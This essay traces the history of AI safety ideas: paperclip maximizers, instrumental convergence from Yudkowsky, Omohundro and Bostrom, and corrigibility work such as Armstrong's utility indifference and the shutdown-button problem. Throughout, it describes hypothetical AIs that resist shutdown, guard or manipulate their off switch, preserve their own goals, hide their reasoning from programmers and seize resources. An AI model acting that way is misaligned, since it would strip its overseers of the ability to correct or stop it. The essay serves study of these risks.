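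In Bostrom's 2003 paper, the AI makes paperclips because its programmers made a mistake in designing its goal system, not because anyone told it to. A training process that goes wrong could count as a mistake of that sort. The AI that manages a factory and receives paperclips as its official goal comes from Bostrom's 2014 book. Readers usually take the 2003 paper to be about the first kind of failure, and the text gives some support for this. Right after the paperclips and the false utopia, Bostrom warns that we should be careful what we wish for from a superintelligence, because we might get it. In 2003 the two versions were more alike than people now tend to assume.

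Yudkowsky's writing from the time only weakly supports his recollection. In the March sentence, he doesn't explain how the AI got its goal. In February 2004 he told Henson that anyone who wants something besides paperclips "should not build a paperclip optimization process", which sounds more like a warning about choosing the wrong goal. He also didn't mention molecules when Henson brought up metal and plastic.

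On the other hand, he warned Goertzel in an email, apparently from around the same time, about an AI that seems to be learning good behavior and then wipes out humanity once it is intelligent enough. This is close to the danger he later described, but in his example the programmer had made the AI selfish on purpose, so it isn't a clear case of an inner failure.

Yudkowsky's most detailed account of how a paperclip maximizer might arise was certainly written after 2003, because it describes engineers training neural networks with TensorFlow, which Google released in 2015. The engineers patch one bad goal after another until they miss one. The terms "inner alignment" and "outer alignment" became common only around 2019. Yudkowsky may well have had the general worry in 2003, but the evidence that he mentioned paperclips first is stronger than the evidence that he meant then what he now says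 he meant.

### From paperclips to squiggles

LessWrong's wiki has given three accounts of where the idea came from. An old version of its *Paperclip maximizer* entry credits Bostrom with first describing it in 2003. The revision history shows that editors later attributed the idea to conversations between Yudkowsky and Bostrom in about 2003, and then to a mention by Yudkowsky on the Extropians list. The two men knew each other, so the conversations are plausible, but no known document records them.

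By 5 April 2023 editors had also renamed LessWrong's entry *Squiggle Maximizer (formerly “Paperclip maximizer”)*, about an AI whose goal is to fill the universe with paperclip-shaped molecular squiggles. A historical note explains that many people had taken the example to be about an outer failure when the intended lesson was about an inner one. The first version of the note gave this intention as a fact. A later editor changed it to say that Yudkowsky "has since stated" it, which is more accurate because his statements are the main evidence.

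The renamed entry's description begins by saying that Yudkowsky first mentioned the squiggle maximizer on the Extropians list, but the sentence that survives from March 2003 is about paperclips. A few paragraphs later, the entry quotes Bostrom's line about transforming the Earth and then space, without naming him there.

One LessWrong user objected strongly to these edits, arguing that they removed the version of the paperclip maximizer people knew from the record, and that retagging old posts under the new name made this worse. The user wrote that, whatever Yudkowsky had in mind, there are now two ideas, each with its own lessons, and the history of one is no argument against using the other.

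That seems right as a matter of history. A new name for the inner failure is useful, but applying it to older discussions makes it harder to see what people meant at the time.

The old idea remains on a separate LessWrong page, *paperclip maximizer*, which defines an agent that counts both how many paperclips exist and how long each one lasts. To this agent, ten paperclips that last 100 seconds each are worth as much as 1,000 that last one second each. The definition doesn't specify how the agent came to want paperclips, and the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on that.

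### What would settle it

Yudkowsky wrote the earliest surviving mention of an AI devoted to paperclips, and Bostrom wrote the earliest surviving explanation of the idea. Neither fact shows who thought of it first or whether one of them got it from the other.

The different meanings are consistent with independent invention, as the reconstruction suggests, but the choice of object makes a shared source, such as a conversation, a lost message or a draft, seem more likely. Thousands of things could serve as an example of a pointless goal, so it would be quite a coincidence for two people from the same small community to settle on paperclips separately within a few months. Coincidence is still possible, because a paperclip is an obvious choice for a trivial manufactured object.

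Bostrom cites Yudkowsky on other points in the paper but cites nobody for the paperclip example. He may have thought of it himself, forgotten where he had heard it, or felt that something so small needed no credit.

A few kinds of document could change the picture.

| If someone found | It would suggest |
|---|---|
| A message by Yudkowsky from before 11 March 2003 about molecules shaped like paperclips | He was right about both the earlier message and its meaning |
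| A draft by Bostrom from before 11 March 2003 that includes the paperclips | Bostrom has the earlier text, unless an even older message by Yudkowsky turns up |
| A draft by Bostrom from before 11 March without the paperclips, and a later one with them | Bostrom added the example after Yudkowsky's message, which would make borrowing more likely |
| An earlier text by a third person | Neither man was first |

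The most useful of these would be Bostrom's original submission to the conference, with its date. But if the idea began in a conversation, there may be no record of it unless one of them mentioned it in writing at the time.

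## Instrumental convergence: Yudkowsky in 2001, Omohundro in 2008, Bostrom in 2012

By June 2001, Yudkowsky had published a version of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would pursue many of the same intermediate goals, in *Creating Friendly AI*. Scholars usually trace the idea to Omohundro's 2008 paper and Bostrom's 2012 paper, and neither Burden et al. nor Häggström credits Yudkowsky with it.

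### "Convergent subgoals"

Yudkowsky discussed the idea in less than three pages of a document about 280 pages long, under the heading "Convergent Subgoals". He called a final goal a "supergoal" and an instrumental goal a "subgoal". He wrote that some subgoals are "convergent across multiple possible supergoals" and will turn up even if nobody designs them in. His main example was becoming more effective, since a more effective AI can better achieve its supergoal, whatever that is.

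Yudkowsky then made the point more exact with the example of an AI that wants to prevent traffic accidents. The AI needs the future to contain something capable that shares its goal, but that doesn't have to be the AI itself. He wrote that a machine with the same goals that had just arrived from the star Aldebaran would be just as good. Survival is a simple way for the AI to make sure that a machine with the right goals exists, and self-improvement is a simple way to make sure that the machine is effective.

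This explains why an AI would usually protect itself, but also implies that sometimes it wouldn't. An AI ought to shut down if a much better machine with the same goals needed the AI's electricity. *Basic AI drives*, an entry in the old LessWrong Wiki, gives nearly the same case as a rare exception to instrumental convergence.

Yudkowsky listed exceptions of his own. His argument covers what he called "generic" goals, which need constant tending or can always be achieved a little more fully. Some goals can be completed once and never undone, and an AI with such a goal has no reason to go on existing afterwards. In a footnote he wondered what the AI would do once every action was worth zero to it. It might become inactive, fixate on a leftover subgoal, or act at random in "the motivational equivalent of an epileptic fit". Another exception is an AI whose supergoal is to end its own existence,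 which would not try to survive.

He also guessed that there is a theorem that any particular AI must have some subgoals that aren't convergent. For example, an AI that wants to cure malaria has to learn about mosquitoes, but an AI that counts blades of grass does not.

Yudkowsky sorted the convergent subgoals into those programmers could use and those they should avoid. The useful ones were self-enhancement, curiosity and an equivalent of the human sense of beauty. The ones to avoid were preserving the current supergoals and turning human bodies into "computronium", matter rearranged to compute as efficiently as possible.

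Yudkowsky explained that any goal an AI could achieve more fully with huge amounts of computing or physical power gives it a reason to convert the whole solar system. Even an extremely small gain makes total conversion desirable, he wrote, unless something in the AI's goals favors leaving things as they are. So by 2001, six years before Omohundro, he had argued that AIs with very different final goals would seek the same resources.

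### Why Yudkowsky wasn't alarmed

Yudkowsky nevertheless concluded that convergent subgoals are "not a killer problem for Friendly AI". He reasoned that an AI pursues a subgoal only because it serves the AI's goals. An AI that values human life would see that turning people into computer parts defeats its purpose, so it wouldn't do it. He found it an interesting fact about possible minds that this step would serve most other goals, but he thought this gave an AI that cares about people no additional reason to take it.

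The danger comes from an AI whose supergoals have gone wrong. Convergence lets people predict roughly what such an AI would do, and Yudkowsky called this the main reason to make sure the first superintelligence is Friendly. He also wrote that programmers don't need to give a Friendly AI a separate supergoal of curiosity, because curiosity will help it to help people. They can also warn a young AI against convergent subgoals whose benefits it may notice before it is intelligent enough to notice the harm.

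Yudkowsky was responding to a worry already common among the people he talked to, that an AI might come to put its own survival first. He described a subgoal "stomping" on a supergoal as one of the failures people asked him about most often. He also complained that when people speculated about motives emerging in AIs, they nearly always picked something humans fear in one another, such as a wish for survival or personal power. He added an account of which subgoals to expect, why they would arise, and when they wouldn't. He didn't say who had raised the worry, so earlier versions may survive in old emails.

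### The Riemann hypothesis and Marvin Minsky

One of those fears was called the Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe. In this scenario, someone asks an AI to settle the Riemann hypothesis, an unproven conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The AI kills everyone by turning all the matter in the solar system into computers to work on the problem.

Yudkowsky thought this could happen in two ways. An AI trying to help people might work on the proof without looking far enough ahead to notice that its method would kill them. He considered this unlikely, because an AI intelligent enough to take apart the solar system should also see the problem, and smaller mistakes of the same kind would already have shown up in the laboratory. As an extra precaution, the AI could check how many grams of matter a plan would affect and think harder about plans that affect a lot.

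The other way is for programmers to make the proof the AI's supergoal. The programmers want the proof only as a means to something else, and not enough to kill six billion people for it, but the AI would receive the instruction without that background. Yudkowsky wrote that this mistake would take "sheer gibbering stupidity", although he saw milder versions of it in many proposals for controlling AI. This fits his later complaint about the paperclip factory, since he already thought in 2001 that no sensible team would give a powerful AI such a goal outright.

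Yudkowsky probably didn't invent the example. In the glossary he recalled first hearing this version, in slightly different words, from Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory. He also mentioned a related plot in James Hogan's 1979 novel *The Two Faces of Tomorrow*, in which researchers use an isolated space station to test whether people could still defeat an AI that defends itself.

Yudkowsky was crediting Minsky rather than himself, and Minsky was alive and could have corrected him, so his recollection is more believable than a claim on his own behalf would be. But he hedged it and didn't say when or where he had heard the story, and no text by Minsky containing it seems to be known. The Alignment Forum's later wiki entry *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* says only that the idea "possibly originates" with Minsky, and it refers readers back to Yudkowsky's document.

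The 2010 edition of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard AI textbook also credits Minsky, less tentatively. Russell and Norvig may have had their own source, but they discuss Yudkowsky's work in the same part of the book, so they may have got the story from him. On this evidence, Minsky quite likely told the story before June 2001, though he may have heard it from someone else. The story concerns a single AI with a single goal, so it doesn't show that Minsky had the general idea.

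### Bostrom's argument about goals

In the 2003 paper that introduced his paperclip example, Bostrom argued for one convergent goal, keeping the goals you already have. If your top goal is X, and you think that turning yourself into someone who wants Y would make X less likely, you won't rationally do it, because you judge the change by your current goals. Bostrom called the point "elementary" and compared it to friendship, since a friend who tries to become someone who wants to hurt you isn't really your friend.

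He limited the argument to minds with a clearly identifiable top goal. People have competing desires that shift with their circumstances, and they may have no top goal, so the argument does not necessarily apply to them.

Bostrom found this reassuring. If a superintelligence starts out friendly, it can be relied on to stay friendly, so he advised designers to give it an explicit top goal. But by the same argument, a superintelligence that starts out with a bad goal, like his paperclip maker, would keep that goal.

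Yudkowsky had made the main point two years earlier. People often asked him why an AI that can rewrite itself wouldn't rewrite its goals. He answered that a Friendly AI would expect unfriendly goals to lead to unfriendly events, which it doesn't want. He also wrote that an AI completely certain of its supergoals has a motive to resist any change to them.

Unlike Bostrom, Yudkowsky considered an AI's tendency to protect its goals a fault to design around. If programmers described friendliness badly, an AI that protected their description would preserve their mistake. He wanted an AI that could recognize that its current goals might be wrong. Bostrom's 2003 paper cites *Creating Friendly AI* for the view that a superintelligence's top goal should be friendliness, not for this argument.

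### Omohundro's economic argument

Omohundro presented his theory on 9 September 2007 at a conference in San Francisco (*Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, Omohundro, 2007). He had also written a longer paper with a mathematical appendix, *The Nature of Self-Improving Artificial Intelligence* (Omohundro, 2007). He posted the paper that most people cite, *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), on 30 November 2007 and published it in a conference volume in February 2008. In it, he set out to show that an AI with harmless goals would need careful design to be harmless, contrary to what a reader might expect.

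Yudkowsky had assumed an AI already organized around supergoals and subgoals. Omohundro argued that an AI of almost any initial design, such as a neural network or a theorem prover, will come to behave like the rational agent of economics textbooks as it improves itself. Such an agent maximizes the expected value of a utility function, which scores how good each outcome is.

In a ten-minute summary in March 2008, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) went through the drives one at a time, mostly using the example of a robot that plays chess. The first is self-improvement. If the robot finds a better way to search for moves, it will play better in every later game, so one change has a very large benefit. A change that accidentally altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so the robot also has reason to study itself closely before it changes anything, and to clarify its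 goals.

Omohundro didn't think a ban on self-improvement would work. If programmers lock a robot out of its own code, a clever enough robot will look for a way around the lock. If they give it an aversion to changing its code, it may build another machine to do the new computations for it.

The second drive is to be rational. A system that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever, using up fuel without ever ending up better off by its own standards. Inconsistent beliefs can also make a system lose money. If it assigns a 60% chance to rain tomorrow and a 60% chance to no rain, it should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains, and 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it doesn't. It would then spend $1.20 and get back exactly one dollar.

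Economists had proved that an agent with no such weaknesses must act as if it maximizes expected utility. The classic proofs start from axioms of rational choice, and Omohundro saw that an AI that had developed messily might not obey them. So he reworked the argument to show that violating them makes the system lose resources, which gives it a reason to fix itself.

Evolution exerts a similar pressure, but only in situations that come up. In the 2007 talk, Omohundro described a bird that attacked its reflection in his family's car bumper for hours a day, for a month. Its ancestors had never encountered a car bumper, so natural selection had not removed the weakness. An AI that examines its own design could find such weaknesses in advance.

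This is the most original part of his theory and also the easiest to dispute. The theorem concerns waste by the agent's own standards, and it doesn't restrict what those standards are. A system that drives from Memphis to Chicago and back may value the driving itself, in which case it has wasted nothing. The theorem alone therefore doesn't show that an AI will care about outcomes far off in space or time, and most of the later drives are dangerous only if it does.

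Omohundro next argued that an AI will protect its utility function. He gave the example of an agent that loves books until an arsonist changes its utility function so that it wants to burn them. By its original standards, everything it does afterwards is terrible. In *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) he used a milder example, in which the chess robot refuses to let anyone add checkers to its goals because it would then play less chess.

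Omohundro knew of three exceptions. An AI could have a strange utility function that rewards it for having a different one. It could delete a part of its utility function that takes up a lot of storage and that it doesn't expect to use. And it could give itself a real desire for revenge and let its rivals see this, to deter them from attacking. Omohundro credited the third to Carl Shulman, who later wrote a paper on the drives for the Singularity Institute.

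A related drive keeps the AI from fooling itself. A chess robot will have an internal count of its wins. If its goal is to maximize that count, it can stop playing and raise the number directly. Omohundro compared this to rats with wires in the pleasure centers of their brains, which pressed a button all day and refused food. If the goal is instead to win real games, raising the count achieves nothing, so the robot has a reason to keep it accurate.

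The argument for self-protection is the shortest. Omohundro (2016) argued in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* that if your goal is to play good chess, and being turned off means playing no chess, you should try not to be turned off. He said his nine-year-old nephew could follow the argument and explain it to his friends. He had expected audiences to accept it and start looking for safe designs, but he recalled people standing up at his lectures, red in the face, to argue.

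The last drive is to acquire resources and use them efficiently. Omohundro pointed out that every physical or computational task takes space, time, matter and free energy (energy in a form that can do work), so having more of these helps with almost any goal. A programmer trying to build a chess machine could end up with one that tries to get a spaceship, because most resources are in space. He called this drive the source of most of the frightening scenarios, and in the 2008 summary he added that such a system has no built-in concern about whom it hurts to get what it needs.

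To be efficient, a system should divide its resources so that an extra unit would help equally in every part. If an extra gram of heart would help a body more than an extra gram of lung, the body should have a larger heart and smaller lungs, until an extra gram would help equally in either. An AI could divide its memory and processing power the same way.

The 2007 talk also included a creativity drive, which Omohundro thought might lead AIs toward things people love, such as music and poetry. Neither the abstract of *The Basic AI Drives* nor the 2008 summary lists this drive. Omohundro never claimed that any drive was unavoidable. An AI need not follow a drive that contradicts its main goals, but it will usually achieve less if it doesn't.

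### Bostrom's five categories

Bostrom named the instrumental convergence thesis in the same 2012 paper where he named the orthogonality thesis. He argued that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve "a wide range of final goals" in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Omohundro had made his claim about almost every sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom's claim is more cautious and doesn't depend on every AI becoming the rational agent described in economics. He sorted the convergent goals into five categories and gave exceptions to several of them.

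The first is self-preservation. If an agent's goal concerns the future, it can usually do more about that goal if it is still around.

The second is keeping the same final goals, which Bostrom called goal-content integrity. He thought it more basic than survival for software, which can copy itself or move to another machine. The important thing for such an agent is that something with its goals carries on. Yudkowsky had made the same point eleven years earlier with his machine from Aldebaran.

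Bostrom's exceptions to this category overlap with Omohundro's. An agent might drop goals that take up too much storage. It might adopt the final goal of keeping its promises, and let others check that it has this goal, because nobody would make deals with it otherwise. He added that an agent might change its goals because others care what its goals are, or because it wants to become a certain kind of agent, such as a compassionate one.

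His third category is cognitive enhancement. Better reasoning and more information both lead to better decisions. If $100 is behind one of two doors and you have to guess which, your choice is worth $50 on average, so it would be worth paying up to $50 to find out. But Bostrom didn't expect agents to want every improvement. An agent that doesn't expect to meet a clever bookmaker loses little by having slightly inconsistent beliefs, and removing the inconsistencies takes effort. This directly qualifies Omohundro's rationality drive. Bostrom's example of an animal with more intelligence than it needs is the sea squirt. Its larva swims until it finds a good rock, then attaches itself for life and digests part of its own brain.

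The fourth category is technological perfection, which means finding better ways to turn resources into whatever the agent wants. Here too, the benefit depends on the agent's position. English weavers, for example, may have had good reason to oppose mechanized looms, which would make their skills worthless. A superintelligence with no serious rivals would have the strongest reason to seek better technology. It would want almost any technology that helped it shape the world, including self-replicating spacecraft.

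The fifth is resource acquisition. Bostrom argued that a superintelligence with no rivals might keep acquiring resources even if its goal were modest. Suppose its only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, there is still a tiny chance that it has miscounted, so it could build equipment to check, and then check again. Each check is worth less than the last, but the AI will keep going if it has no better use for its resources. Similarly, an AI whose goals concern only its home planet could use the rest of the galaxy to build defenses for it. It would need very few resources to do this, since one self-copying probe could start the whole process.

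Yudkowsky had already seen in 2001 that even a tiny gain could justify converting the solar system. He had also said that an AI might have no use for anything after completing a one-time goal. The example of the 32 paperclips gives good reason to doubt that exception in practice, because an AI that is never quite certain it has finished always has something left to do.

Bostrom admitted that it is much less clear what a superintelligence should do if other powerful agents have already claimed the resources or might exist undetected.

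### The three lists

The table sets out what each author included and what he added to the earlier work.

| Intermediate goal | Yudkowsky, 2001 | Omohundro, 2007–2008 | Bostrom, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival | Included. **New:** it matters only as a way to keep a machine with the same goals in existence | Included. **New:** the argument that even a chess robot would resist being turned off | Included |
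| Keeping current goals | Included, as something to avoid | Included. **New:** two of his three exceptions, storage costs and a purposely adopted desire for revenge | Included. **New:** the name "goal-content integrity" and further exceptions |
| Becoming more intelligent | Included, as "self-enhancement" | Included. **New:** the argument that self-improvement makes any AI economically rational | Included. **New:** reasons to prefer less intelligence or knowledge |
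| Curiosity | Included | Partly covered by creativity, in 2007 only | Covered by the value of information |
| Sense of beauty | Included | Mentioned under creativity, in 2007 only | Not included |
| Accurate measures of success | Discussed elsewhere in the document | **New** as a separate drive | Not included |
| Better technology | Not included | Covered by efficiency | **New** as a separate category |
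| Resources | Included. **New:** even a tiny gain could justify converting the solar system | Included. **New:** the argument from four physical resources that every task needs | Included. **New:** the argument that even a limited goal could lead to unlimited expansion |

"New" here means new among these three authors. The idea that a machine might defend itself, for instance, is much older than 2001.

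### Who got the credit

In a footnote, Bostrom called Omohundro's two papers "pioneering" and wrote that his own treatment differs in some substantial ways, "although the underlying idea is the same". He objected mainly to the word "drive", because it suggests an urge like hunger. He noted that most people have good reasons to file their taxes, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. The footnote doesn't mention Yudkowsky's "convergent subgoals", although in 2003 Bostrom had cited the document that contains them.

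The Singularity Institute also treated the idea as Omohundro's, although Yudkowsky, its founder, had published it in 2001. In 2010 the institute published a paper by Shulman called *Omohundro's "Basic AI Drives" and Catastrophic Risks*. Bostrom cited Shulman's 2010 work when discussing agents that change their goals to make their promises credible. The LessWrong Wiki said that Omohundro was the first to explore the idea, which is wrong unless "explore" means writing more than a few pages about it.

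Yudkowsky doesn't seem to have publicly claimed the idea as his own. He doesn't claim it in his 2021 remark, in *AGI Ruin*, or in the passage the LessWrong Wiki quotes, where he explains that an AI needs matter and energy whether its goal is to make paperclips or to fill a galaxy with happy beings.

Yudkowsky would have a fair case for priority. The 2001 passage states the general idea, argues for it, and gives examples and exceptions, which is much more than he had written about orthogonality by then. Like Matthew's account of natural selection, it is a short passage in a long work mostly about something else. But Omohundro did more than publicize the idea. He tried to show that AIs of any design would end up with these goals, and he treated the goals as a reason for alarm, whereas a reader of Yudkowsky's section could easily have come away reassured.

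Yudkowsky and Bostrom both used the word "convergent", but this is weak evidence of influence because it is an ordinary word for different things arriving at the same place. Omohundro also said that AIs would "converge" on one design, which doesn't establish whether he had read Yudkowsky.

### Later proofs and objections

These arguments were all informal, apart from the economic theorems that Omohundro relied on. In 2021 Alex Turner and four co-authors proved a version of the idea in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*. In a simple case that illustrates the proof, an AI must choose between two doors. The first leads only to being switched off, and the second lets it pick any of three other outcomes. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be its favorite, the AI has a 75% chance of choosing the second door. With 999 outcomes behind that door, the chance is 99.9%.

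Turner and colleagues showed that in a certain class of mathematical environments, most goals favor keeping options open, which often means avoiding shutdown. The theorem applies to agents that choose perfectly and describes possible goals as a whole, so it doesn't predict which goals a training process will produce. Turner and colleagues cited Omohundro and Bostrom for the original idea.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow was more skeptical. He pointed out that Bostrom infers what an agent will probably pursue from what would be useful for it to have. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. Some people reply that a superintelligence could get money or technology at very little cost. Gallow answered that a cost is something you don't want, so this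 reply assumes we already know something about what the AI wants.

He then imagined an AI with randomly chosen desires and asked which options it would pick more often than chance. He found that it would tend to prefer options that leave less to luck, preserve its desires, or give it more choices later. Having more choices can overlap with having more power, but it isn't the same thing. He found no general tendency toward survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology or resources. An AI whose only desire is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible would be slower if it stopped to gather resources first.

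Gallow concluded that instrumental convergence gives at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe by default. His result depends on treating an AI's desires as random, and he granted that training might make some desires much more likely than others. Like Turner and colleagues, he credited Bostrom and Omohundro with the idea. He also quoted Yudkowsky, but for the map of possible minds and the line about people being made of atoms an AI could use for something else. The similarly skeptical 2026 paper *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* also credits Omohundro and Bostrom.

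Gallow confirmed only one item on Bostrom's list, the preservation of desires. Yudkowsky had argued for it in 2001 and Bostrom in 2003, both before Omohundro's first paper on the drives.

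## Corrigibility: who had the concept, who gave it the name

If instrumental convergence is right, most AIs would resist being shut down or having their goals changed, even if they knew their programmers had meant to give them different goals. A corrigible AI would let its programmers do either, and ideally would help.

### The off switch before 2001

In a BBC radio talk in May 1951, Turing supposed that people might keep thinking machines subservient by cutting the power at the right moments, and said that we would still feel greatly humbled as a species. He was talking about human pride, and didn't suggest that a machine might try to keep its power on.

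Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took the problem more seriously in a 1960 *Science* article. He warned that machines may act too fast for people to stop them, much as a driver may notice a wall only when it is too late to brake. If we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, he argued, we had better be quite sure that its purpose is the one we really want. In his account, people fail to stop the machine because they are too slow, not because it resists being switched off.

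Good gave reasons in 1970 why cutting the power might fail, and by 2008 Omohundro had argued that even a chess robot would resist being turned off. All four men described ways to lose control of a machine. Good came closest to describing a machine that wants its makers to stay in control, with his 1965 condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile enough to tell people how to control it.

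### Correction with the AI's consent

Yudkowsky described such a machine at length in *Creating Friendly AI*. He argued that programmers can't just add a rule to an AI that rewrites its own code, because the AI will eventually notice that the rule doesn't fit with the rest of its thinking. He concluded that safeguards need the AI's consent.

Yudkowsky thought a well-designed AI would agree that it needed safeguards. If you showed a young AI a second one of much the same design and asked whether the second needed safeguards, the first would probably say yes, because the second was new and untested. He expected the first AI to reach the same verdict about itself, since nobody would have given it the human habit of judging in its own favor.

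He then described how programmers correct an AI. They read its output to work out what it currently takes friendliness to be, compare this with their own, better understanding, and change the AI to bring its understanding closer to theirs. An AI that wants to be friendly wants this process to succeed, so deceiving the programmers would work against its own aim. For this to work, the AI has to think of friendliness as something separate from its current goals and treat those goals as only probably right.

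An AI that had already gone wrong might not want correction and might hide its thoughts. Yudkowsky wanted the AI to agree, while it was still sound, to precautions that its later self couldn't defeat, such as a log of its thinking that it couldn't alter. He admitted that the programmers might be wrong instead, in which case hiding would be friendly. But he judged a faulty AI both more likely and more disastrous. An AI that is convinced it should deceive its programmers has therefore probably malfunctioned.

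This described most of what people now call corrigibility thirteen years before it had that name. It is entirely informal and assumes that programmers can build an AI that doubts its own goals in the right way.

### Armstrong's detonator

Armstrong (2010) assumed much less goodwill. In *Utility indifference*, he imagined an AI whose motives nobody fully understands, and a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy the AI at the first hint of betrayal. This is little protection by itself, because a very intelligent AI would first take control of the explosives or the person.

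Armstrong proposed making the AI value being blown up exactly as much as not being blown up. It might still turn against people, but it would have no reason to complicate its plan by dealing with the detonator first, so the person in the room could then blow it up.

To do this, the programmers choose a chance event, such as a quantum measurement, that will set off the explosives if it comes out as 1 and leave them alone if it comes out as 0. They don't change how the AI values worlds where the result is 0. Where the result is 1, they replace its original utility *u* with

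*v* = *u* − U(E₁) + U(E₀)

Here U(E₁) is the average utility of the worlds that share the same history up to the measurement and then get a 1, and U(E₀) is the average for those that get a 0. If the AI expects a utility of 100 when it survives and 0 when it is blown up, the formula adds 100 to every world with an explosion, so the AI now expects 100 either way. Armstrong proved that an AI with this utility function makes the same decisions before the event however likely the explosion is.

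The method requires someone to be able to edit the AI's goals, but not to understand them. Armstrong also warned that an AI that improves itself might not keep the correction, though he thought it usually would.

Arbital's *Utility indifference* calls Armstrong's report the first proposal for technically solving any part of corrigibility. Yudkowsky apparently wrote much of Arbital, so its crediting someone else is more believable. Armstrong's AI doesn't care about the detonator, but it isn't corrigible in the full sense, because it has no wish to help anyone correct it and may be planning to take over the world.

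### The shutdown button

On 18 October 2014, MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced a report on "a new problem area" called corrigibility. Nate Soares, Benja Fallenstein and Yudkowsky of MIRI and Armstrong of Oxford wrote the report. They published it at a workshop in Austin, Texas, the following January, so people usually date it to 2015.

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) say in *Corrigibility* that a corrigible AI at least tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably assists them. It doesn't deceive or manipulate its programmers, and it tends to repair broken safety measures or report the problem. It also preserves the programmers' ability to correct it, even when it modifies itself or builds other AIs.

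The paper rejects two easy ways to get this behavior. One is to make the AI uncertain about its goal. Suppose programmers tell an AI to find out what gives people the most inner satisfaction and to maximize that. They assume that if anything goes wrong, they can tell the AI they are dissatisfied. The AI might investigate whether opiates or stimulants work better, start drugging everyone, and resist being turned off. The approach fails because the mistake is in the instruction to maximize satisfaction, and the AI is uncertain only about what satisfies people.

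This is also a problem for the plan in *Creating Friendly AI*. Yudkowsky had seen part of the problem in 2001 and wanted the AI to treat even its own code as only evidence of what its programmers thought best, but he had no mathematics for that kind of doubt. Soares and colleagues wrote that they were "not even close" to formalizing an agent that understands it might be flawed.

The other easy answer is to penalize deception. An AI with the wrong goal would still benefit if its programmers believed it had the right one, so it would search for ways to mislead them that didn't meet the definition of deception. Soares and colleagues thought it was a mistake to build a machine that would run such a search, even if its programmers expected the search to fail.

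They then studied a deliberately simple case. An AI takes one action, its programmers either press a shutdown button or don't, and the AI takes a second action. It has one utility function for normal work and another that rewards shutting down. The task is to combine them so that the AI meets five requirements:

1. It shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It doesn't try to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
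3. It doesn't press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other AIs, or new versions of itself, only if they obey the button too.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

The natural first attempt is to use the normal function if nobody presses the button and the shutdown function if somebody does. Suppose the machine that counts blades of grass values carrying on at 10 and expects a 50% chance that the engineers will press the button. It could give up 1 unit of value to guard the button, which cuts the chance to 10%, or to alarm the engineers, which raises it to 90%. The table shows the value it expects from each choice.

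| The machine's choice | Shutdown worth 2 | Shutdown worth 20 | Shutdown worth 2 or 20, with Armstrong's correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone | 6 | **15** | **10** |
| Guard the button | **8.3** | 10.1 | 9 |
| Alarm the engineers | 2.7 | **18.9** | 9 |

If shutdown is worth 2, the machine guards the button, because guarding it is worth 0.9 × 9 + 0.1 × 2 = 8.3, compared with 6 for leaving it alone. If shutdown is worth 20, the machine's best option is to alarm the engineers. The second case may be more dangerous, because doing something terrible is the surest way to make people press a shutdown button.

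Setting the value of shutdown at exactly 10 would work here, but only while the machine's prospects stayed the same. If it won a lottery and could afford to count far more grass, it would again have a reason to guard the button.

Soares and colleagues therefore used a version of Armstrong's correction that depends on what the machine does. To the value of shutdown, they add the value the machine would expect if nobody pressed the button, and subtract the value it would expect from shutting down. If the machine guards the button, carrying on is worth 9, and shutdown becomes worth 2 + 9 − 2 = 9. If it leaves the button alone, both are worth 10, so the machine is worse off by 1 if it interferes.

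The machine will also shut down when someone presses the button. The correction depends only on the machine's first action, so it is fixed by the time the button is pressed, and the machine can then do better only by following the shutdown function.

### Why the problem stayed open

This design fails the fourth requirement completely. Before anyone presses the button, the machine acts as if nobody ever will, so it won't give up anything to keep the button working.

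Suppose the machine is writing software to control the cranes on a building site. Software that brings the cranes to a safe stop takes a little more effort, so carrying on is worth 9.9 with it and 10 without it. Without the safe software, pressing the button would be a disaster, which the shutdown function scores at −1,000. The correction makes up the full difference between shutting down and carrying on, however bad the shutdown, so here it adds 1,010 and raises the score to 10. The machine therefore chooses the unsafe software.

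The design also gives the AI strange reasons to press its own button. Suppose an AI gets 10 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. If it only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the AI would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed, and the correction would make shutdown worth 10 as well. The AI therefore builds the arm, even though the arm can't affect how the coin lands. An AI that couldn't reach its button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it had bad luck, so that its programmers would press the button.

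Soares and colleagues thought a different way of reasoning about what would have happened might solve the coin problem. The crane problem looked harder, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method. They also couldn't say how much normal work an AI should give up to keep its button working. An AI willing to give up any amount might spend all its resources checking the button repeatedly.

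Even "shut down" was hard to define. An AI constructing a building could endanger people by abandoning its machinery at once, but safely taking the building apart might keep the AI running for days. The paper concludes that a solution "does not yet exist" and that any eventual one may look nothing like this model.

MIRI kept working on the problem. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* reproduces parts of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book. The supplement describes workshops on the problem with various mathematicians, including an International Mathematical Olympiad gold medalist, and says that nobody came up with a really good idea.

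### Who chose the word

In 2021 Koen Holtman, a researcher who had written papers on corrigibility, published an overview of how people used the term. He wrote that Robert Miles had coined it and that the 2015 paper had introduced it to the field.

This post led Yudkowsky to say, with some doubt about his memory, that he had coined the word himself. He thought it had come out of brainstorming, possibly at a MIRI workshop.

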